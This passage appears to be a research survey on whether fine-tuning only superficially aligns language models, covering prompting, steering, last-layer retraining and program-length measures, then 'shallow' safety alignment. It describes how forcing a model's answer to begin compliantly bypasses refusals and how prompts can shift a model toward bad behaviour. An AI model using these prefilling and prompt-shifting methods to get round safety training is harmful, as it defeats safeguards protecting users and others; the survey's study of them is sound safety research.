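Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They studied "thinking" models, which write out long chains of reasoning before answering. From each one, they extracted a classifier that identifies what kind of reasoning step comes next, such as checking a result. They then generated text with the base model. Where the base and thinking models predicted different next tokens, they used the classifier to choose one of 5 to 15 learned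 vectors and added it to the base model's internal activations, which pushed the model toward that kind of step.

Steering the base model with a handful of vectors, on only 5 to 12 percent of tokens, recovered about 76 percent of the advantage that thinking models trained with reinforcement learning had over it on mathematics problems. For models trained by SFT on a stronger model's reasoning, steering recovered about 11 percent. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already has, while SFT on another model's reasoning can teach it new ones. Alternatively, a handful of vectors may be too crude to reproduce what SFT changed. Recovery rose to between 15 and 20 percent for the larger SFT models, possibly because more capable base models had less to learn.

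Lin and colleagues' percentages therefore look typical of SFT and of the assistant training of 2023, but they don't hold for fine-tuning in general. A lower percentage also doesn't mean that the training achieved less.

### Replacing fine-tuning with a prompt

If a base model already has the abilities an assistant needs, a prompt might be enough to make it act as one. Lin and colleagues tested this with URIAL, a fixed text of about 1,000 tokens that goes before the user's request and leaves the model's weights unchanged. It contains general instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless, followed by three example exchanges. The example answers engage with the question, list details where appropriate, and end with a summary. In one, the assistant declines a request to harm somebody and offers constructive advice instead.

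GPT-4 graded the answers to 800 ordinary prompts for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT graded safety on 200 harmful ones. The table gives the average over all six qualities, with the safety score in brackets:

| Base model | Plain prompt | URIAL | Official tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 (1.57) | 4.33 (4.29) | 4.47 (5.00) |
| Mistral-7B | – | 4.63 (4.92) | 4.44 (4.75) |
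| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 (1.50) | 4.74 (4.96) | 4.67 (5.00) |

URIAL beat the tuned versions of the two stronger base models and came close to the tuned version of the weakest. It also moved safety scores most of the way from very poor to nearly perfect, so base models can evidently recognise and decline many harmful requests. When URIAL used eight examples instead of three, with one of the added examples about safety, Llama-2-7B's safety score rose to 4.97, but its scores for the other five qualities all fell. Like LIMA's results on 30 sensitive prompts, these scores are averages over a fixed set of requests and don't measure how well a model resists a determined attacker.

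URIAL also relies partly on human feedback. Lin and colleagues modelled its examples on the answers of ChatGPT and similar assistants, which they suggest favour lists because of the human feedback in their training. They adapted the general instructions from those Meta supplied for its tuned Llama 2 models. A short prompt can convey much of what makes a good answer, but only after people have worked that out. Lin and colleagues also say that tuning may still be necessary for programming, mathematics and agents.

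The results depend a lot on the choice of models. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested URIAL on nine base models with MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades the answers to a request and a follow-up out of 10. All nine base models had a lower average than their official tuned versions. On first answers alone, URIAL beat the tuned version only with Llama-2-70B and the original Mistral-7B, the same two models as in Lin and colleagues' study. *RIDE* (2025), which refines URIAL's examples, also reports a base model beating its tuned version, but that model is again the original Mistral-7B, whose tuned version may just have been easy to beat.

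The gap was wider for more capable models. Llama-3-70B averaged 6.40 with URIAL and 8.74 after tuning, while GPT-4's base model averaged 6.50 and the tuned GPT-4 averaged 8.99. Most of the gap came from the follow-ups, where GPT-4's base model scored 5.04 and the tuned GPT-4 scored 9.03.

URIAL's examples contain no follow-ups, which explains part of the problem. When Zhao and colleagues extended the three examples to two turns, Llama-3.1-8B's score on second answers rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still below the tuned version's 7.73. LIMA improved in a similar way after Zhou and colleagues added 30 dialogues. Adding more examples to the prompt improved first answers, but scores levelled off after 10 to 30 examples.

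Fine-tuning on the same examples had no such ceiling. With Mistral-7B, prompting and fine-tuning gave almost identical scores on first answers up to about 50 examples. Beyond that, only fine-tuning kept improving. Fine-tuning also improved second answers, even though the training data had no second turns, whereas adding more single-turn examples to a prompt made second answers worse. On Llama-3.1-8B, prompting was better with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 or more to catch up. A few examples are therefore enough to show a model how to answer, but fine-tuning seems to generalize more broadly.

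Zhao and colleagues also noticed that URIAL owed some of its success to Lin and colleagues' settings for generating text, which made the model always choose its most probable token and penalised repetition. With these settings and no examples, a later version of the Mistral-7B base model scored 6.61 on first answers, against 7.00 with URIAL. More random sampling hurt the base model badly but hardly affected the tuned one. One would expect this from the drop in branching factor, since a tuned model has few bad tokens left to sample.

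Another way to change a model's answers without changing its weights is to steer it as it writes. In *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this only at points where the base model is uncertain. There, they multiply its probability for each candidate token by e^(βV), where V is a second model's estimate of how good the answer will be and β sets the strength of the steering. In several tests, Qwen3 base models steered at as few as 20 percent of tokens matched or beat the official tuned versions, though the results were weaker for Llama 3. Steering only the first part of an answer worked less well than steering at uncertain points throughout.

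This is good evidence that a strong base model needs help at relatively few points. But the help comes from a second model of the same size, which Hu and colleagues trained with scores from a reward model. The method therefore still depends on preference learning, which happens in the second model instead of the assistant. Another reward model scored the results, so they don't directly measure what people would prefer.

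### Following instructions by accident

Hewitt and colleagues asked how little training would make a base model follow instructions. They measured each model's win rate against the same base model after normal fine-tuning on LIMA's data, with an AI judge choosing the better answer. A model as good as the fine-tuned one would win 50 percent of the time, while Llama-2-7B without any fine-tuning won 2.4 percent.

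They first deleted the requests from LIMA's examples and trained on the answers alone. This training gives the model no information about which answer belongs to which request, but the model still won 43.3 percent of comparisons. The result was nearly the same for OLMo-7B, an open model whose developers had not deliberately put instruction data into its pretraining.

The base models seem to have learned how requests and answers fit together before fine-tuning. Hewitt and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B a request and compared the probability of the right answer with that of a good answer to a different request. The base model gave the right answer a higher probability 80.4 percent of the time, slightly more often than the tuned model. But it assigned a higher probability to other kinds of text, such as a further question, than to either answer.

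Zhao and colleagues found something similar with prompts. Showing a base model only the answers from URIAL's examples worked almost as well as showing it the full exchanges. But pairing the answers with the wrong questions lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 7.81 to 2.13 when the prompt had six examples. So a base model doesn't need to see the connection between questions and answers, but it will pick up a wrong connection if the prompt shows one.

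In another experiment, Hewitt and colleagues trained models on a single narrow task. A Llama-2-7B model trained only to write poems won 22.9 percent of comparisons on general requests, and one trained only on school mathematics problems won 23.7 percent. When asked how US states got their names, these models gave more or less sensible explanations rather than verse or sums. They used the style of their training data mainly when a request resembled that data. The exception was a model trained on records of chess games, which answered nearly everything with chess moves and won 2.1 percent.

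Finally, they used no training at all. They wrote three rules that score every possible next token, turned the scores into probabilities, and combined these with the base model's:

p(w) = p_base(w) × p_rules(w) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The rules gradually raise the chance of ending the answer, penalise tokens that have already appeared, and change the probabilities of 15 fixed words by the same amount at every step. With these rules, Llama-2-7B won 24.4 percent of comparisons. Removing any one of them brought this down to between 10 and 16 percent.

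This answers the chess objection for basic instruction following, because the changes needed there are simple. It strongly supports the claim that a few examples are enough for assistant-like behaviour, and arguably shows that even those are more than necessary. But the model won only 24 percent of comparisons with a modestly tuned model, and many of its answers were coherent without being very good.

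The ease with which models learn to follow instructions raises a safety concern. One of the rules makes words such as "I" and "We" less likely because the base model used them to begin mistaken refusals. A model trained on poems learns to follow general instructions without seeing an example of one it should decline. Hewitt and colleagues therefore advise developers who adapt a model to a narrow task to test it as thoroughly as a general-purpose chatbot.

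### Can a base model give the tuned model's answers?

A prompted base model can score highly and still give answers that differ in content from the tuned model's. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) compared the content of base and tuned models' answers to open-ended questions from LIMA's data and to questions on controversial topics.

Tuned models gave less varied answers than base models, but each answer covered more. On the controversial questions, Llama-2-7B typically said yes or no in about 37 words, while its tuned version wrote about 412 words and usually presented both sides. Anything in a base model's answer that the tuned model left out tended to be unhelpful. Tuning therefore changed how much an answer included and whether it took a side, as well as its tone, though perhaps by combining material that the base model would have spread over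 several attempts.

Lake and colleagues then tried to prompt the base model into giving the tuned model's answers. They measured similarity as the number of word stems two answers share, divided by the number that appear in either. On the LIMA questions, the base model's answers with their best prompts had a similarity of 0.33 to the tuned model's, compared with an average of 0.34 between two answers by the tuned model to the same question. On the controversial questions, the figures were 0.31 and 0.36. They conclude that tuning captures the useful part of what a base model can do without extending it.

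That is probably about right for the models and questions they studied, which went up to 7 billion weights and included no programming or mathematics. But the best prompts contained a summary of the answer the base model was supposed to reproduce, so someone had to run the tuned model first. The comparison also favored the base model, because it used the most similar of that model's five attempts but the tuned model's average similarity to itself. A user normally has no summary and sees only one attempt. Under those conditions, with a plain prompt, the base model scored 2.21 out of 5 for helpfulness on the controversial questions, and the tuned model scored 4.78.

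## How much does fine-tuning add to what pretraining taught?

Lake and colleagues compared base and tuned models on open-ended questions, which have many acceptable answers. Mathematics problems usually have only one, so they make it easier to tell whether fine-tuning added ability or only improved the presentation. On these problems, accuracy keeps rising long after a model has learned the right format, which is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning teaches only style. But a base model also needs very little new information to reach a good average score.

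### More examples, fewer wrong answers

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on one task at a time: school mathematics, programming, following detailed instructions, or answering questions that require one fact to work out another, such as what government post the star of a certain film later held. They used only SFT, with 100 to 10,000 examples where the task had enough data, and scored the models on benchmarks rather than by raters' preferences.

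Accuracy P grew with the number of examples D roughly as a power law,

P = aD^(1/b),

where a larger b means a flatter curve. For Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, a standard test of school mathematics, a was 19.47 and b was 7.66. That works out at about 36 percent correct after 100 examples, 48 percent after 1,000 and 62 percent after 7,500, the whole training set. Each tenfold increase in data multiplies accuracy by about 1.35. If the curve held that far, getting to 90 percent would take some 120,000 examples.

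The curve for programming was much flatter. With b at 23.43, 100 examples gave the same model 82 percent of the accuracy that 10,000 did. So even under a power law, a small dataset can be nearly enough, depending on the task.

To see what the extra examples were teaching, Raghavendra and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of mistake. Training had taught the models to lay out their steps in a set format, and format errors had mostly levelled off by 100 examples. Reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling with more examples. The researchers also report that reasoning errors in mathematics correlated very closely with the total number of mistakes (r² = 0.98). But format errors also correlated closely with the total (r² = 0.93), and each figure comes from only four versions of one model, so the error counts are better evidence than the correlations.

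They also compared two Llama-3-8B models, one tuned on LIMA's thousand examples and the other on a thousand GSM8K problems. The LIMA model got 14.7 percent of the GSM8K test right, and the GSM8K model got 46.5 percent. When GPT-4o judged the same answers with LIMA's comparison prompt, it preferred the LIMA model's answers 84.4 percent of the time and the GSM8K model's 0.24 percent of the time. As with the imitators of ChatGPT, style counted for more than accuracy, but on the two-fact questions the judge favoured the more accurate model.

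Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the superficial alignment hypothesis is "at best, an over-simplification". They read it as predicting that a few examples would saturate performance, but Zhou and colleagues had claimed only that a small set could "sufficiently" tune a model. Raghavendra and colleagues' own curves also show how much depends on pretraining, since better base models stayed ahead throughout. Llama-3-8B does better after 100 mathematics examples than the older Llama-2-7B does after 7,500, when it reaches only about 22 percent.

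### Drawing abilities out, or putting them in

A model that improves with training may be gaining a new ability or learning to use an existing one more dependably. Lambert took the second view in *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects. He argues that post-training, meaning all the training after the bulk of pretraining, extracts and amplifies useful behaviours the base model already has. He compares this to Formula 1 racing, where a team starts the season with a new chassis and engine, then gains most of its speed from aerodynamics and other adjustments. The developers of OLMoE, a small open model, raised its average benchmark score from 35 to 48 by improving post-training while leaving pretraining mostly unchanged.

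This sounds like the superficial alignment hypothesis, and Lambert treats the two as related. But while Zhou and colleagues think fine-tuning draws out a format, Lambert thinks it also draws out behaviours such as working through a problem in many steps, which can change whether the answer is right. Lambert's best evidence is that reinforcement learning on a few thousand mathematics problems achieved more than supervised fine-tuning on millions of worked solutions, which would be strange if the model were learning mathematics from scratch.

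In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) usefully separate elicitation, which makes a model more reliable at a behaviour it could already reach, from creation, which makes a new behaviour reachable. It is hard to tell which has happened because hardly anyone knows everything a base model saw in pretraining. Lambert accepts that fine-tuning can teach new skills but thinks it is usually safer to assume the model was already exposed to them.

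*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) argues that no amount of post-training can elicit a capability the model never acquired in pretraining, citing the success of SFT on a thousand reasoning examples. This is true by definition if "elicit" means drawing out something already there. If it means "teach", the claim can't be right in general, because SFT trains a model to predict the next token just as pretraining does, and nothing about the method prevents it from adding new capabilities.

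Raghavendra and colleagues tested this with 100 news events that happened after Llama-3-8B's pretraining data ended. They fine-tuned the model on one direct question about each event, then asked another question that combined the event with a second fact. Accuracy on the combined questions rose from 12 to 37 percent. It rose from 27 to 55 percent for a version that had first learned multi-step reasoning from data without any of the new events.

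The researchers infer that reasoning training helps a model absorb new knowledge. But the two versions gained almost the same amount, 25 and 28 points, so the reasoning training mostly raised the second one's starting score. It made a clearer difference when the researchers put the event in the prompt, with gains of 22 and 44 points. Fine-tuning did add facts that pretraining could not have supplied, but a hundred news items are a tiny addition to what a model knows, and the hypothesis is only that knowledge comes "almost entirely" from pretraining.

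For skills, the cleanest evidence comes from models whose whole training the experimenters control, as in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025). Reinforcement learning could reliably carry reasoning over to a new kind of context, but only if pretraining had included at least a little of that context. Adding a training stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning, with the same total compute, beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 percent on the hardest unfamiliar problems. Later training seems able to make a skill dependable when the base model's wasn't, but only if pretraining has introduced it.

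What later training adds also depends on how much of it is done. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used about 147,000 GPU hours of reinforcement learning for its reasoning model R1, about 5 percent of the 2.8 million it used to pretrain the base model. Lambert points out that the share has been growing since, and now expects the elicitation view to hold only for lighter post-training, such as specialising a finished model. Claims about what fine-tuning can't do may turn out to be true only of the small amounts of fine-tuning used in 2023.

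### What the last layer can learn

A language model's last layer turns the network's internal summary of the text so far into a score for every possible next token. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, count as superficial whatever a base model can pick up by retraining this layer alone. If h is the internal summary and W the layer's weights, the scores are Wh. The researchers froze everything that produces h and trained only a correction ΔW, giving

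(W + ΔW)h.

ΔW was chosen to minimise the KL divergence between the adjusted base model's next-token probabilities and the tuned model's. With ΔW, the base model could learn to pick different words, but it could not change how it processed the text before picking them.

Chen and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights. The table gives results for the smaller one, alongside URIAL's prompt and fine-tuning on LIMA's data:

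| Version of Llama-2-7B | Mathematics problems right | Truthful and informative answers | Harmful answers to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7% | 34% | 66% |
| Retrained last layer | 14.0% | 66% | 0% |
| Official tuned version | 23.0% | 68% | 0% |
| URIAL prompt | 4.9% | 41% | 7% |
| Tuned on LIMA's data | 5.8% | 42% | 84% |

Retraining the last layer recovered all of the tuned model's safety on this test and matched the tuned model on a test of toxic language. Across the two model sizes, it recovered 58 percent of the gain in mathematics and 78 percent of the gain in truthfulness. Almost all of the truthfulness shortfall came from the larger model, which scored 55 percent with a retrained last layer and 71 percent after full tuning.

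In one example, the models were asked for the total cost of three orders of pastries. The model with the retrained layer set out the steps and got each subtotal right, but then added 204, 160 and 330 to make 894. The tuned model gave the correct total, 694. Setting out the steps helped, and probably accounts for much of the recovered accuracy, but adding the subtotals requires combining information from several places in the text, which happens in the layers that stayed frozen.

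Refusing harmful requests was among the easiest behaviors to add, while mathematics, which few people would call alignment, needed a deeper change to the model. The frozen layers must already have represented harmful and harmless requests differently enough for the last layer to answer them differently, so training only had to connect that difference to words of refusal. A model can therefore get a perfect score on a list of harmful requests after a very limited change.

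This result is limited because Chen and colleagues took their training questions from the same four datasets as the test questions, so the last layer was trained to refuse the kind of request it was later tested on. Every request in the safety test was also harmful, so refusing too often could not lower the score, though the mathematics scores show that the model didn't refuse everything. But the learned correction was fairly general. When the researchers trained a version that works from the base model's top-ranked tokens and attached it to the 13-billion-parameter model, that model's harmful answers also fell from 80 percent to zero.

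The last row of the table shows that teaching a model to respond politely doesn't automatically teach it to refuse harmful requests. Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers more often after training on LIMA's data than before, presumably because it had learned to do what users ask and had seen only 13 examples of refusals. The retrained layer did better because it was trained to copy Meta's tuned model and so, like the models that imitated ChatGPT, benefited from earlier human feedback.

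### Counting the bits

The last layer is only one part of the network, but in Llama-2-7B it has about 131 million weights. A prompt changes no weights but affects every layer. To decide which of these is more superficial, Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure them all in the same unit, the length of a computer program.

In their framework, a task consists of a set of possible inputs X, a probability distribution p that says how often each input comes up, and a scoring rule S that grades each answer. For school mathematics, S is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The score of a program P is its average grade,

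score(P) = E[S(x, P(x))], with x drawn from p.

The complexity of task T at performance d, given a model with weights θ, is the length of the shortest program that uses the model and scores at least d:

C(T_d | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P_θ) ≥ d }.

Here P_θ is the program with access to the model. Without a model, a program that solved 90 percent of school mathematics problems would presumably have to be very long, since it would need to contain English as well as arithmetic. Under the superficial alignment hypothesis, a short program is enough for many tasks that would otherwise need a long one, provided it has access to a pretrained model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues plot the best score they can get at each program length, without setting a limit on what counts as short.

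Training data, adapters and prompts all become runnable programs. A program built on data contains compressed examples, which it unpacks and uses to fine-tune the model before answering the questions. A program built on an adapter, such as LoRA, contains the adapter's weights and attaches them to the model. A program built on a prompt contains the compressed prompt and puts it in front of every question. A program's length includes its script and the examples, weights or prompt it contains, but not the model or standard software libraries.

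The model itself compresses the examples. A token to which it assigns probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. Examples whose tokens the model assigns high probability therefore add very little to the compressed length.

The programs were very short. On GSM8K, the base models alone scored between 2.6 and 29.6 percent. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised the score of Olmo3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, to 72.2 percent. A program of 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph in a standard image dataset, raised it to 78.4 percent. In translation from English to French, 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B's score on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, from 22.6 to 34.4. Most of such a short program is code, because the scripts for prompting or for training on examples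 take roughly 2,800 to 3,700 bits without any text about the task.

Prompts scored best among the shortest programs, training examples among those of medium length, and adapters among the longest. Pretraining was essential at any length. Olmo3-7B never scored above 1.1 percent on GSM8K when starting from random weights, compared with 67.6 percent from the pretrained weights.

The best scores could require far more information. SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, stopped improving on GSM8K only when the program reached about 6 gigabytes, the size of a complete copy of its weights, so the program in effect replaced the whole model. This probably greatly overestimates the information the task requires. The GSM8K training data compresses to about 4 megabytes, and a program that contained the data and repeated the same training should produce much the same model.

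Developers' own post-training made the programs much shorter. The pretrained Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K, and 25 million bits on a test of instruction following. After post-training, programs longer than roughly 10,000 bits did little better on either test. This may be partly because the post-training had included training data for both.

Post-training also raised the best scores. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no program that took the pretrained SmolLM3 above 58.4 percent on GSM8K, but post-training, which used about 150 gigabytes of data, brought it to 82.8 percent. They have not shown that the base model can reach scores between these two figures with a short program. Their results therefore support the hypothesis much more for good performance than for the best performance.

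They answer Raghavendra and colleagues this way. A task can require only a short program to score 70 percent but a very long one to score 95 percent, so steady gains from more data don't contradict the finding that a little data can improve performance a lot. This seems right, though it defends the hypothesis partly by weakening it. Against Chen and colleagues, they argue that retraining the last layer gives programs that are neither short nor accurate, and that knowledge can count as superficial even if a single layer can't read it. By their measure, short programs found by other means can achieve much of the improvement in mathematics that Chen and colleagues called deep.

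Every figure is an upper bound, because no procedure can compute the true complexity of every task and someone may always find a shorter program. Reinforcement learning has already produced some very small changes. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) raised a Qwen model with 7 billion weights from 76 to 91 percent on GSM8K by training 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. The numbers control how far the weights move in directions fixed in advance. SFT with the same 13 numbers reached only 83 percent.

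This model had already been through instruction tuning, and the pretraining data for Qwen models may have included similar problems. The gain also depends on the test setup. In another set of experiments, the model scored 88 percent before further training and 92 percent after training 13 numbers. Across six mathematics tests, training 13 numbers raised the average score from 40 to 50 percent, while training all 7.6 billion weights raised it to 55.

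A short program can also take a lot of work to find, and its length doesn't measure that work. Morris and colleagues used about 90,000 graded attempts at GSM8K problems to find their first 13 numbers. Vergara-Browne and colleagues trained their adapters on full datasets of up to 395,000 examples, but counted only the finished weights toward program length. Similarly, a developer might need a great many human judgements to find a few-kilobyte change to a model, so the small size of the change would not show that the judgements were unnecessary.

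### An average over which inputs?

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested mathematics, translation, instruction following and, in an additional experiment, logical inference between sentences, but they did not test safety. One could apply their definition to refusal by letting S be 1 when a model declines a harmful request or helps with a harmless one. But the score would still be an average over a fixed distribution of inputs, p, whereas reliable alignment has to hold for inputs that an attacker chooses.

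A definition for the worst case replaces the average with a minimum:

C_worst(T_d | θ) = min { length(P) : S(x, P_θ(x)) ≥ d for every x in X }.

The program now has to score at least d on its worst input. Any program that does this also averages at least d, so worst-case complexity is never lower than average-case complexity. But a program can average at least d and still score below d on some inputs. With grades of 0 and 1, a program that fails on 1 percent of inputs has an average of 0.99 and a minimum of 0. If p gives some inputs zero probability because nobody thought to include them, a program can fail on all of those inputs and still have a perfect average.

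Suppose that 99 percent of the harmful requests in a test contain one of twenty alarming words, and that harmless requests never do. A very short program that refuses any request containing one of these words would do nearly perfectly on the test, but it would fail on every harmful request that avoids them. Handling those requests requires working out what the user wants to do, and we can't tell from the length of the word list how long a program for that would be.

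The gap between the two lengths can be very large. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) describes a task in which each input is a string z of n zeros and ones, preceded by an extra number that reveals the answer. The answer is g(z), where g is a function with no pattern to exploit. A program that reads the extra number is always right. But an attacker who can shift each number slightly can erase the extra number while leaving z readable, and the program then has to compute g(z).

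Nakkiran proves that this can take exponentially more computing time. For a random g, the program is almost always exponentially longer too, because nearly every such function needs a table of about 2^n bits. With n = 30, the table takes up 134 megabytes, while a program that reads off the extra number needs only a few bytes. Nakkiran calls the extra number an "easy but fragile" feature, and the list of alarming words plays the same role in refusal.

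The proof shows that such tasks exist, but it does not show that refusal is one of them. A pretrained model might already have learned the equivalent of g. If it represents the purpose of a request well, a short program might be enough to make it act on that purpose in every case. Chen and colleagues' results at least show that base models can distinguish many harmful requests from harmless ones. But someone would still have to find that program, and training that rewards average performance on ordinary requests does not favor relying on a request's purpose when its wording works just as well.

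*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* offers a more specific reason for pessimism. It treats a language model as a mixture of a badly behaved part with weight α and a well-behaved part with weight 1 − α:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

If training makes α, the weight on the bad part, small, the model behaves well on average. But a prompt can raise that weight, because text more typical of the bad part makes the model more likely to continue in the same way. If α is 0.001 and each sentence of a prompt is ten times as likely under the bad part as under the good part, three sentences make the two parts about equally likely. Average behavior before the prompt doesn't reveal this, though real models may not divide so cleanly into two parts.

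Nobody can test every input, so researchers have looked for measures between the average and the worst case. Jones and colleagues use the worst-query risk, the highest probability of bad behaviour among n queries:

max p(xᵢ), for i from 1 to n.

The risk of a harmful answer can only rise as the number of queries grows, and researchers found that it rises regularly enough to forecast. In tests of misuse, they used 900 queries to predict the risk for 90,000, and 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. However, all the queries came from the same source, and the simulated attackers didn't adapt to the model's replies, so the forecasts don't cover someone who looks for a new kind of weakness. Even a single query can need a lot of testing. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that some queries produce a harmful answer only after 10,000 or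 more attempts.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using their framework to judge whether a developer can safely publish a model's weights, by measuring how much the model shortens the program for an unsafe task. The pretraining that makes it easy to turn a base model into an assistant could also make it easy to adapt the assistant to unsafe tasks. A developer needs a program that works on every input, but average performance is the right measure for a harmful task, because an attacker can discard the failures and only needs a program that works often enough to be useful.

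## Why does safety training act mostly on the first few words?

A base model needs little help to look safe. Chen and colleagues stopped Llama-2-7B from giving harmful answers on a test by retraining only its last layer, and starting the answer with a few fixed words works nearly as well. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that safety training mostly taught models to produce such opening words, and called this problem shallow safety alignment.

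The study used models from 2023 and early 2024. Researchers have since found the same pattern in somewhat newer open models, proposed several explanations for it, and developed training methods that affect words further into the answer.

### What a refusal does to the rest of the answer

Qi and colleagues gave 330 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, Meta's tuned version of Llama-2-7B. The model began 96.1 percent of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Google's Gemma-7B assistant began 96.7 percent of its answers with "I am unable".

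They then tried the same requests on the base models, with GPT-4 judging which answers were harmful. For Llama-2-7B, 68.6 percent were. When the researchers made each answer begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1 percent without any further training. Other stock openings left it between 5 and 16 percent. With Gemma's base model, the best opening reduced harmful answers from 85.4 to 1.0 percent. People who write "I cannot" seldom then do what they refused, and base models learn this pattern in pretraining.

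Safety training could therefore work mostly by making a few opening words more likely. To test this, Qi and colleagues took harmful answers written by another model and compared the tuned and base models' predictions at each token. The KL divergence between the two models' predictions was much higher over the first few tokens than later. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in the newer Llama 3.1 8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 early in the answer to about 0.5 later. This comparison requires the base model's probabilities, so outside researchers can generally make it only for open models.

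Lin and colleagues saw a similar decline on ordinary requests, so it isn't specific to safety. But it matters more for safety, because a harmful answer that begins without a refusal may continue to the end, while an ordinary answer that begins without the usual pleasantries is still reasonable. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers 42.1 percent of the time when it was made to start compliantly for five tokens, and 57.0 percent of the time with 40 tokens.

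These results also suggest that shallowness is a matter of degree. Even after 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the model avoided finishing it more than 40 percent of the time. It would presumably have done worse if its safety had consisted only of an opening phrase.

### How a model can look safe while the rest stays unchanged

The probability of a particular harmful answer is a product of two factors:

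P(harmful answer) = P(first token) × P(rest given first token).

The second factor is the probability that the model continues with the rest of the harmful answer once it has written the first token. Training can make the product small by shrinking either factor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model starts a harmful answer 70 percent of the time and, having started, finishes it 95 percent of the time:

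| Model | First token | Rest given first token | Whole harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.665 |
| After shallow training | 0.001 | 0.95 | 0.00095 |
| After deeper training | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.00005 |

A test with 330 harmful requests would probably find no failures in either trained model. But if the answer is made to start compliantly, the model's own chance of starting that way no longer matters. The shallowly trained model then finishes the harmful answer 95 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for the deeply trained model. The usual safety test measures only how often a model gives a harmful answer when it writes the opening itself, so it can hardly distinguish the two.

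SFT leaves the second factor high because the training data has no examples of stopping partway through a harmful answer. When people are asked to write a good answer to a harmful request, they refuse in the first sentence.

RLHF could in principle do better, but it can only penalise what the model writes. Let p be the probability that an answer starts compliantly, and q the probability that a compliant start leads to a harmful answer. If each harmful answer receives a penalty of one point, the expected penalty is pq, and lowering q by 0.1 reduces it by 0.1p. That reduction is 0.07 points per answer when p is 0.7, but only 0.0001 when p is 0.001. At the lower value, only about 100 of 100,000 training answers to harmful requests would start compliantly and could be penalised. So once the model has learned to refuse immediately, RLHF does almost nothing to change how it continues after a compliant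 start.

Early in training, before p has fallen, RLHF could reduce both factors. Reducing p is probably easier, because the same few words work as a reply to nearly every harmful request, while recognising halfway through an answer that it has gone wrong depends on the answer's subject.

### Teaching a model to turn back

If the training examples never show a recovery, one remedy is to add some that do. Qi and colleagues built 256 examples from harmful requests, harmful answers and refusals. In about half, the refusal came directly after the request, and in the rest it came after a fragment of the harmful answer, up to 100 tokens long. Text of this second kind breaks off abruptly and is incoherent, so human writers and well-behaved models would be unlikely to produce it. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on these examples and, to keep it from becoming less helpful, on ordinary requests paired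 with the model's own earlier answers.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers after a five-token compliant start | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Harmful answers after a 40-token compliant start | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Ordinary answers preferred to DaVinci003's | 51.8% | 49.5% |

The KL divergence from the base model also rose at later tokens, as one would expect if the training had affected later parts of the answer. The model became only slightly less useful.

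This is good evidence that shallow training causes part of the weakness, since deepening the training removed most of it. But the compliant starts in the test closely resembled the ones in the training examples. Against another kind of attack, which works through the prompt, the success rate on the same requests fell only from 36.5 to 18.4 percent. The model had also been through Meta's full safety training, so the result doesn't show that 256 examples would be enough for a base model.

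The remedy complicates the argument about small datasets, because a few hundred examples made the model's behaviour less superficial. This suggests that the original training was shallow because it left out some situations, not because it used too little data. A developer could add a million more examples of immediate refusals without teaching the model to stop partway through an answer. However, someone had to notice that this situation was missing before anyone could write examples of it.

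### Why later words teach the model so little

Qi and colleagues explained which situations are missing from the training data. Other researchers have asked why training has so little effect on the later words, even in the refusals that the data contains.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, start from the fact that language models tend to continue in whatever way a text has begun. They call this autoregressive consistency. In its strict form, for any small number ε there is a position t_c after which the base model gives the next token y of the training answer a probability of

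P(y given the text so far) > 1 − ε.

A model learns little from a token it already predicts confidently. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), each update pushes up the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the base model gives "I" a probability of 0.1 as the first word of a refusal and gives a later word 0.99, the push on "I" is 90 times stronger (0.9 versus 0.01). The opening words therefore get most of the training, and the rest of the refusal comes from what the base model had already learned.

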